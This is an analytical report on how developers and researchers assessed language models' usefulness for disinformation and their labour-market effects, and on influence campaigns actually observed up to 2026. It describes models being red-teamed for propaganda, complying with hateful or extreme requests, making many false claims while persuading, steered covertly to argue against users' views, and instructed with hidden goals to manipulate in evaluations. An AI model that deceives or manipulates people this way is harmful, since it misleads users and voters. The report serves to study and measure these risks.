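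The researchers considered their results a low estimate, since a hostile government would have more money and fewer scruples. They also thought that governments such as China's and Russia's could almost certainly train a comparable system, though with more difficulty. If so, keeping GPT-3 from them would only have delayed them. CSET recommended targeting the fake accounts and other infrastructure that spread propaganda, whether a person or a machine wrote it. That is mostly a job for social media companies, and it did not depend on OpenAI withholding anything. The study contributed evidence from outside OpenAI about a model that the public could not yet try.

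### Codex and the first plan to study jobs

OpenAI's work on jobs began with programmers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) described Codex, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on publicly available computer code. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of test problems that each asked for a short program matching a description. OpenAI included an analysis of the hazards in the paper, with a short section on the labour market, partly to encourage other large research projects to do the same.

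In the paper, OpenAI expected a modest effect on productivity because software engineers spend much of the day on tasks other than coding, such as talking to colleagues, writing specifications and upgrading old systems. As a hypothetical example, if an engineer spends 40 of every 100 hours writing code and Codex halves that time, the same work takes 80 hours. Even a model that wrote all the code instantly would leave 60 hours of work. The argument holds for a model that only writes code, but not for a later model that can also write specifications and upgrade old systems. OpenAI allowed for this and expected larger effects in the long run as capabilities improved.

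The paper also describes a smaller, less obvious effect on packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers build on and other people maintain. Codex suggested some packages more often than others. If programmers came to rely on its suggestions, the model could make some package authors more successful than their rivals, even if nobody intended it.

The paper listed measures a developer could take against misuse when offering a model as a service, such as reviewing users, limiting how much each could generate and monitoring for abuse. It called for more study of the effects on jobs. A year later, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), also from OpenAI, listed economic impacts among its hazards. To address these, it recommended research, tools to forecast the impact of future models, and partnerships to study the labour market.

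In *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models*, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) proposed studying effects on productivity, employment, skills, competition between firms, consumer prices and inequality. To measure productivity and employment, for example, they suggested giving Codex to some workers, teams or firms at random and comparing them with the rest. They also suggested following teams over time and checking job advertisements for new requirements.

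Unusually, the agenda treated job loss as a safety issue. Manning and colleagues cited evidence that people who lose their jobs can suffer lower earnings for years, worse health and strain on their families, and that sharp falls in demand for labour have led to social unrest. They proposed that developers consider projected economic effects, among many other factors, when deciding "if, when, and how" to release a system, so a forecast of job losses could in principle have delayed a model's release.

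The proposed studies could not have delayed the release of Codex, because programmers were already using it through GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. Most of the studies needed a product already in use, because a product that nobody has cannot affect job advertisements or prices. The plan was to learn from Codex in order to judge its successors. OpenAI (2022) gave the same reason when it invited outside researchers to take part, and it offered some of them free use of its models and introductions to its customers.

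The approach suits a technology that improves gradually within one occupation. It is less useful when the next model can do many new kinds of work, because even an excellent study of how Codex affects programmers would reveal little about how a better language model might affect translators.

### GPT-4: both risks in one document

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document that describes the dangers a developer found in a system and what it did about them. The card, part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), covered influence operations and economic impacts along with weapons, cyberattacks, privacy and other subjects. OpenAI studied influence operations and economic impacts in quite different ways, although both were part of the same assessment.

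OpenAI had red-teamers try to make the model produce propaganda for influence operations. They concluded that it could "rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor. It gave plausible suggestions for setting two factions of a group against each other, and it could write a realistic message to a target when given personal details about them. It also wrote text favourable to autocratic governments in several languages. It was less useful where a propagandist needed to be accurate, because it tended to invent facts.

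The GPT-4 system card relied on expert judgement rather than measurement to assess propaganda risks. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to be better at propaganda than GPT-3 because it was better at related language tasks. For weapons, red-teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research. This comparison gives a rough measure of how much the model adds to existing tools, but the card includes no such measure for propaganda.

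The section on jobs had even less testing behind it. OpenAI reviewed existing research, reported some conversations with companies that had used GPT-4 early, and predicted that the model would in time affect even jobs that require years of education, such as legal work. It noted that automation had often increased inequality in the past. It also raised the possibility that a chatbot could entrench established businesses, since a model that always gives the same answer to a question about the best bagels in New York sends everyone to the same shop. The section did not estimate how many jobs might change or disappear. (Within days of the launch, OpenAI researchers separately published estimates of which occupations were exposed.)

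The work on misuse led OpenAI to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, partly by using a second copy of GPT-4 as a grader. People wrote rules for judging answers, the grader applied them, and training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The released version was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. OpenAI also used automated systems and human reviewers to look for abuse, and could warn, suspend or ban users.

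It is hard to tell how much this hindered propagandists, because the 82% covers forbidden content in general and OpenAI gave no separate figure for disinformation. Refusals work best when the request itself reveals the harm, as a request for bomb-making instructions does. A request for 50 short posts in praise of a new tax looks the same whether it comes from a campaign volunteer or from someone with 50 fake accounts. The released model also complied with some plainly hateful requests. When one tester asked for an antisemitic statement that Twitter would not remove, it wrote a politely worded one.

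Propagandists working in languages other than English, such as Polish, had a further advantage because OpenAI had designed and tested most of its safeguards in English and from an American point of view. The company acknowledged that it had not tested them thoroughly in other languages.

The assessment of effects on jobs did not change the model or the terms of its release. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring these effects by running experiments with workers, surveying users and firms, and giving researchers access. It described the economic impact as a matter for "policymakers and other stakeholders". They received the warning on the day of the launch.

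OpenAI considered a longer delay because it worried that launching GPT-4 would push rival companies to hurry and neglect safety. That worry was one reason it had spent six months on safety work before the launch. It recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how different launch plans would affect the race between companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI launched without the extra six months. The GPT-4 system card includes no similar forecast of how the delay would affect disinformation or jobs.

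## How can a model's usefulness for disinformation be measured before release?

OpenAI relied on red-teamers' opinions of the propaganda GPT-4 produced, but researchers have since developed better methods. They work out what a propagandist lacks, test whether a model will help, and run experiments to see whether its output changes people's minds. Some also use other models to simulate the audience, which is quicker and cheaper than recruiting people.

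### Finding the bottleneck

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, what they would do with it and what holds them back today. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) presents a threat model for influence operations, which are organised and usually covert campaigns to change what a population believes or does. It draws on a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

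The authors looked separately at the people behind a campaign, their behaviour and the content they spread. They expected cheaper writing to attract more propagandists, including firms that work for hire. They thought campaigns would grow larger and might add new tactics, such as chatbots that talk to one target at a time. They also expected propagandists who know little of their target's language or culture to write more convincingly. They expected campaigns to become harder to find because they would no longer contain the copied and pasted text that often gives them away.

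A propagandist needs a capable model, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience that believes it. A developer mostly controls the first two, so an assessor has to identify which of the four is the bottleneck. For the propagandist who wants ten thousand Polish posts, the analysis might look like this.

| Task | What a model could add | A possible test before release |
|---|---|---|
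| Writing | Thousands of varied posts | Time an editor with and without the model |
| Translation | Idiomatic Polish | Have native speakers grade posts without knowing who wrote them |
| Personas | Consistent invented lives for fake accounts | Have red-teamers run several characters for a week |
| Targeting | A different version for each group | Compare tailored with generic messages in an experiment |
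| Distribution | Little from text alone, though a model that can use a browser might help run accounts | Try it on a simulated social network |

A model's usefulness for disinformation depends on who is using it. Machine translation into Polish, for example, helps a small group with no Polish speakers a great deal but adds little for a government that already employs some. Goldstein and colleagues also thought that almost any government could afford to adapt a public model for its own purposes, so a developer's restrictions would hinder small groups more. They called the whole exercise "inherently speculative", and the guesses in a threat model still need to be tested.

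### Red-teaming and refusal tests

The easiest test is to ask the model for propaganda and count how often it refuses. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for harmful positions, including ones that could radicalise people. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, and the researchers didn't need tricks to get round its safeguards. A propagandist who is refused by one company's model can therefore try another company's.

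Extreme topics are the easiest for a model to refuse, so a model could score perfectly on this test and still write the propagandist's posts about a new tax. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an expert study for the European Commission, Vanschoren (2025) warned that skilled attackers may get round any fixed set of test questions, and called for human red-teaming alongside them. He said the evaluation of harmful manipulation was at an early stage.

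Refusals are even less informative for open-weight models, which users can retrain to comply. Refusal tests also show only whether a model will attempt persuasion. Researchers need to test its output on people to find out whether it persuades them.

### How a persuasion experiment works

In a typical experiment, each participant first rates a statement such as "the government should raise this tax" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A computer then randomly assigns some participants to chat with a model instructed to argue for the statement. The rest, the control group, chat about something unrelated or do not chat at all. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

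Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuaded group ends at 60 and the control group at 51. The effect is the difference between the final averages, or 9 percentage points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the conversation is the only likely cause of the gap. The control group shows how much answers would have changed anyway, here by one point. The first rating lets researchers adjust for people's starting views and see whether the model converted opponents or only strengthened supporters' views.

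An effect of 9 points on this scale means that the average answer moved by 9 points, not that 9% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved a little, or a few people a long way. Other experiments report the change in the share of people who support a policy, also in percentage points, so readers need to check which measure a study uses.

A cheaper method is to ask people how convincing they find a text. Researchers in the Cornell study of GPT-2 asked readers about credibility, and OpenAI relied mainly on raters' impressions of persuasiveness when it assessed its o1 model in 2024. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, object that such impressions rarely match a message's real effect on attitudes. A developer that relies on them could seriously overestimate or underestimate how persuasive its model is.

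### What makes a model persuasive

The largest of these experiments was reported in *Science*, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions, so they could estimate how much each added to the models' persuasiveness.

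| Change | Added persuasion, in points on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method (leading companies' own models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
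| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. An assessor who tested only the published version of the small model would have missed a third of the persuasive effect it could have.

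Personal information added surprisingly little to persuasiveness, given how much people worry about messages tailored to each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and it found no clear benefit from interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found a conversation with GPT-4o 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it. Their result is more convincing because their sample was much larger. It means that a test of persuasion in conversation would overstate the effect of posts, which are what a propagandist wants.

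The models persuaded mainly by packing conversations with factual claims, many of which were wrong. Across the experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be wrong.

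The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When told to invent information, one model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An assessor therefore needs to measure accuracy separately, because disinformation and an honest argument can get the same persuasion score.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied real votes, including the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The study randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), noted that the chatbots were less accurate when they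 supported right-wing positions. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

### Comparing models with human persuaders

A propagandist can already hire people, so an assessor needs to know how much better the model is than those people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants typed messages to a partner without knowing whether it was a person or an AI.

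| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a £1,000 prize, so they had good reason to try hard. They later had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points afterwards.

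The AI won because it was fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that a short post by a model would persuade about as well as one by a skilled writer. A propagandist would gain more from the model's advantage by running a chatbot than by publishing short posts.

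Comparisons between chatbots and human persuaders go out of date quickly. In the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, which used models from 2024 and early 2025, a chatbot was about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. A year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reported that seven newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

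Disinformation campaigns also aim to change behaviour, not just attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no correlation between a model's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. An assessor who cares about protests, donations or votes therefore has to measure the model's effects on them directly.

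### Google DeepMind's manipulation test

Most of these experiments used models that were already public. Google DeepMind ran its own experiments for Gemini 3 Pro and published the first results with the model's release documents. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) later gave a fuller account in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for nine studies on public policy, finance and health.

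The researchers distinguish manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, from persuasion by evidence. In one version of the test, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had the same kind of goal, but the researchers did not instruct it to manipulate and told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. When the topic was public policy, participants could then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a non-profit organisation the researchers had invented.

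The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not told to. Both versions changed beliefs about public policy more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. An assessor who only counted manipulative replies would have wrongly concluded that the version told to manipulate was much better at changing minds.

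Results also varied with subject and country. The model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one country applies in another.

King (2026), announcing the work for the company, described it as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world". That description is generous, because the study used paid participants and imaginary charities, and Akbulut and colleagues are more careful about its limits. They state that they did not assess how a model could be used to produce content for influence campaigns. They tested a chatbot that manipulates the person using it, whereas a propagandist would use the chatbot to deceive other people.

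### Letting models play the audience

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and a developer may have several versions of a model to compare in the weeks before a release. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test on people and a quicker one in which one model tries to change the opinion of another model playing a voter. After several rounds, the voter gives a final opinion, and the assessors check whether it has moved towards the target opinion.

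The weakness is that a simulated voter may not behave like a real one. When Google DeepMind generated artificial conversations, the persuading model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with people. Akbulut and colleagues think this was because the simulated participants behaved differently.

The reward model from the *Science* experiments did better, probably because it was trained on tens of thousands of real conversations. People found the replies it chose more persuasive, but the gain was much smaller with the leading companies' models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. A proxy that works well on one kind of model may therefore be much less useful on another.

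Counting factual claims is simpler still, since software can do it in minutes. Across 13 groups in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But in the earlier *Science* experiments it accounted for only 44% across all conditions, and a count cannot predict what people do when their behaviour does not follow their attitudes. These proxies are useful for choosing which versions to test on people, but they are not yet good enough to replace those tests.

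### From percentage points to votes

A persuasion experiment measures the effect on people who have already agreed to take part. To estimate the effect of a campaign, an assessor also needs to know how many people it reaches and how quickly the effect fades:

minds changed = people reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect that lasts

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for immigrants in the US illegally by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, the effect was about 5 points. The researchers also bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, only 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages in a conversation with it.

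Suppose the propagandist shows a similar advertisement to a million Polish adults and these American figures apply to them. For the longest period, the table uses Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 finding that about 14% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months.

| | If everyone talked to the chatbot | If 0.9% did |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 8,800 |
| Extra supporters immediately (13%) | 130,000 | 1,150 |
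| Extra supporters after five weeks (5%) | 50,000 | 440 |
| Extra supporters after five to ten months (14% of the first effect) | 18,200 | 160 |

The first column shows the result if the million adults behave like participants in an experiment, and the second shows the result if they can ignore the advertisement. The two results differ by more than a hundredfold, far more than any two models differed in the experiments. If an opposing campaign wins over 300 people in the same five weeks, the net gain falls from 440 to 140. Some of those people will not vote, and others will vote on a different issue. A gain of 140 could still decide a very close local election, but it would rarely decide a national one.

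It is also hard to measure before release how long the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues had to wait months to do this, and few developers would delay a release that long. An assessor therefore has to use the rate of decay measured for older models, which may not apply to the new one.

Costs are just as uncertain. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each person it persuaded, compared with $100 for conventional video advertisements. However, they assumed that chatbots would keep all of their experimental effect in real life and that advertisements would keep only 1%. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals about the advertisements, and chose the lowest answer to be cautious. The median answer was 14%. With that figure, an advertisement's real-life effect would be 0.7 percentage points (14% of the 5 points found in experiments). At five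 cents a view, each persuaded person would then cost about $7, which would make advertisements cheaper than the chatbot.

### When nobody has to listen

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After a month, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

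Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure, based on three questions, detected a covert effect about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

Most of the chatbot's users gave it few chances to persuade them. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a subject linked to everyday worries about money and work. After five weeks only a third of users had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. By the end, 40% of users still had not encountered it. The researchers had also predicted from earlier conversations which users would give the chatbot the most openings. These users heard the argument more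 than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded by it.

Covert persuasion also made its targets somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it.

The experiment tests the threat of a company quietly steering its own chatbot, not that of a propagandist using fake accounts on a social network. The researchers also kept the instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade, so a more determined company might achieve more. But the same team measured both effects in the same group of users and found a tenfold gap. Assessors should therefore read a result from a paid survey as the effect of a conversation that has already begun, and they have to estimate separately how many such conversations there will be.

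The number of conversations depends heavily on platforms, which decide who can open an account, whose posts appear and how quickly to remove fake accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that online messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A model's developer can't measure a message's reach in the laboratory, and may not know which platform a propagandist will use.

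### Persuasion or cheaper propaganda

Most of the experiments test whether AI is more persuasive than a person. A propagandist may care more about whether it is cheaper, because a model that writes no better than a person can still be very useful if it does the work of twenty people.

Suppose a human writer produces 50 posts a day, so 10,000 posts take 200 days. If a model writes the drafts and an editor checks 1,000 a day, the work takes ten days, which cuts the cost of writing by 95%. The campaign's total cost then falls by 76% if writing was 80% of the budget, but by only 19% if writing was 20% and most of the money went on accounts and advertising. Evaluators therefore need a threat model to tell how much the model would help a particular campaign.

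A cheaper campaign does not necessarily reach more people. Readers have limited time and platforms limit what they see, so publishing twenty times as many posts will not attract twenty times as many readers. Some of the benefit of using a model may instead come from avoiding detection. If every post is worded differently, investigators lose one of their main clues, and the campaign may last longer before a platform removes it. Persuasion experiments do not measure this benefit.

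For social media posts, cost and detectability probably matter more than persuasiveness. The best models' short messages seem to be little more persuasive than a skilled writer's, but the models can produce many more of them. For chatbots, cost and persuasiveness are harder to separate, because the model's persuasive advantage comes from its speed, and no propagandist could afford to hire enough people to hold thousands of long conversations at once.

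An assessor could measure the saving fairly easily before release. Two groups of volunteers would each have a day to produce as many usable Polish posts as possible, one with the new model and the other with existing tools, including older models. Native speakers would judge the posts without knowing which group wrote them, and a team of investigators would try to identify which posts came from the same source. The experiment would need far fewer people than a persuasion trial, and its results would be closer to what the propagandist wants to know.

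## Did the disinformation that was predicted arrive?

Developers and researchers have warned since 2019 that language models could produce large amounts of political disinformation. Propagandists did start using the models, largely as predicted. But until 2026, most of the campaigns that investigators found reached few people, and researchers have not shown that AI-made disinformation decided a national election.

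### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3, and what it saw

When OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it built its rules and detection systems around the risks it and others had predicted, such as misleading political content. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. Some were sending spam for dubious medical products and others were acting out racist fantasies, neither of which had featured prominently in OpenAI's early assessments.

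OpenAI had also misjudged the form that political disinformation might take. People in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on how often customers broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater danger. CSET's test of GPT-3 had already found that the model excelled at short messages, so on this point an experiment was a better guide than the history of earlier campaigns. (In 2026 an Iranian campaign did use ChatGPT for long articles.)

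The review is weak evidence that forecasters had overrated disinformation. OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and its service had a waiting list for most of the period. It also did not say how many of the hundreds of misusers it detected were propagandists. A government that had its own model, or was willing to wait, did not need to apply for access.

### The elections of 2024

The warnings were especially strong before the 2024 elections. That January the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk. Commentators called the US presidential race the "first AI election", as The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recounts, and experts warned of a flood of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI.

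Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, compared the warnings with 78 uses of AI that *WIRED* magazine had collected from that year's elections around the world. In 39 of them they found no intent to deceive. One Californian candidate, for example, had lost his voice to laryngitis and used a clone of it to read out what he typed. They estimated that making something similar to any of the other 39 without AI, perhaps by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a count of false claims about the US election in which "cheap fakes", made with only ordinary editing or footage from another event, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

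In the best-known deceptive case, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. The street magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* (2024). The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers an explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. It found that political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote someone, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. Those risks would not deter a foreign government.

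Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison of costs is convincing for a single video but much less convincing for the propagandist's ten thousand posts, which would take a human writer 200 days. A journalist compiling a list of election deepfakes would probably never notice those posts. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have gaps, though another list, begun in September 2023, had only 133 entries.

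Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, also found few viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes, with 16 in the 2024 British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections together. They found no evidence that AI had changed a result, but had very little data on how people who saw such material then voted. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the large effects predicted for 2024 did not happen and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more.

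### Is there a shortage of misinformation?

Before the 2024 elections, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits the spread of misinformation much more than supply does. False stories are already plentiful and free, and most go unread. A small, vocal group does most of the reading. Its members tend to distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views, and they can already find as much misinformation as they want, so new false stories mostly compete with old ones for the same readers.

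The same paper gives reasons to doubt that better or more personal falsehoods would change much. Photoshop has let people make convincing fakes for decades, and most people rarely see misinformation of any quality. Tailoring a message to one voter does not make it cheaper to deliver.

Simon, Altay and Mercier added that AI can improve reliable news too. Suppose that 98 of every 100 news items a person reads are reliable and two are false. If AI makes the reliable items 1% more appealing, the person reads about one more of them. False items would have to become 49% more appealing to gain as much. The ratio is 49 in this example, and they put it between 20 and 100. This calculation assumes that one true article makes up for one false one, which is doubtful if the false one gives the wrong date for an election.

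Their argument explains why crude fakes do so well, since people who want to believe a story don't examine it closely. The argument is weaker outside wealthy democracies, where they acknowledge there is less data. They also set aside the possibility that chatbots could befriend many people and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". Later experiments found models persuasive in conversation, though few people accept an invitation to talk to one.

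OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo similarly told NPR, in a report on Michigan Public (2024), that AI helped propagandists produce more material and translate it but did not solve their main problem, which was getting it in front of people in a credible way.

Limited demand protects people much less from fraud and sexual deepfakes, which received less attention than elections in the early forecasts. A fraudster can make a good living from a few victims, and a fake sexual image can harm the person it depicts even if few people see it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write romance advertisements and fake job offers in more natural English. Simon, Altay and Mercier warned in 2023 that alarm about democracy could overshadow such harms.

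### What developers found when they looked

A developer that runs its model as a service can see some of what propagandists do with it. OpenAI has regularly reported on the campaigns it has shut down. It described five in May 2024, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none scored above 2 on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which rates campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far their message spreads beyond its first audience, for instance into the mainstream press.

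OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ten cases of misuse, including covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI reported that people were adding AI to their existing methods rather than inventing new ones. More of them were using several companies' models, and one operation, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier ban.

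The campaigns became more varied in 2026. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Propagandists also used other developers' models. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. The early tests of a model's writing did not cover this kind of planning.

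In October 2026 OpenAI reported two campaigns that had spread much further, a Russian one that it scored 5 and an Iranian one that it scored 4 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The Russians ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. They also circulated a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

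The episode that spread furthest began in Peru, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operatives claimed to have posed as an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one school had held such an event. After a Polish news site reported it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

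The score of 5 does not prove that the predicted AI disinformation arrived. AI produced only a minority of the Russian material, and the operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. In some of those reports, they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The scale measures how far a message spreads, so a high score also does not show that anyone changed their mind.

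The Iranian campaign is better evidence about AI, although its score was lower. Its operators invented at least seven journalists, used ChatGPT to help pitch and polish articles, and placed almost 100 of them in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that such an operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. Better writing helped the articles reach readers by getting them past editors, whereas Simon, Altay and Mercier had treated the quality of misinformation and the difficulty of reaching people as separate problems. However, at least one outlet let anyone post in its community section without review, and the articles often drew few comments or shares.

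### The 2026 midterms

US officials and researchers feared that foreign governments would use AI to plan and spread propaganda before the November 2026 midterms. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) reported in mid-October that Russia had been the most aggressive online, but that it was unclear whether anyone was yet using the new AI-planned tactics against the midterms.

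A few days later, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. It appeared the day after early voting began, and more than 850,000 people watched it before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers judged that the video was probably AI-generated and linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian-aligned group that had made a similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Jessica Brandt describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026).

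Nearly a day after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. Brandt attributes this to a "data void", a period when a false claim is online but reliable reporting about it is not. The group may not have planned this, but the chatbots spread its claim to more people, a month after both companies had announced election safeguards.

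Probably few people used chatbots for information about the election. In a survey cited by Bode and Groome (2026) in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, only 8% of US adults said they had. They also describe an audit in which chatbots' answers to practical questions about voting were mostly accurate, about 92 to 95% of the time, with more errors in Spanish.

Domestic political groups used AI on a much larger scale than any known foreign campaign, in advertisements that they paid to promote. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the spending at more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle. That implies less than about $63,000 in 2024, so low that the earlier count may have missed some advertisements. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported in October that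 more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI. AI-generated advertisements from a conservative non-profit group also distorted Talarico's words and positions, according to Tuquero (2026) in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*.

These groups spent the $187 million on promoting the advertisements, which supports the sceptics' claim that reaching people is the expensive part. But the groups could afford it, and early threat models had concentrated on foreign agents with fake accounts. An assessor who looked only for covert campaigns would have missed the largest documented use of AI in the election.

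### Swarms of agents, and campaigns nobody notices
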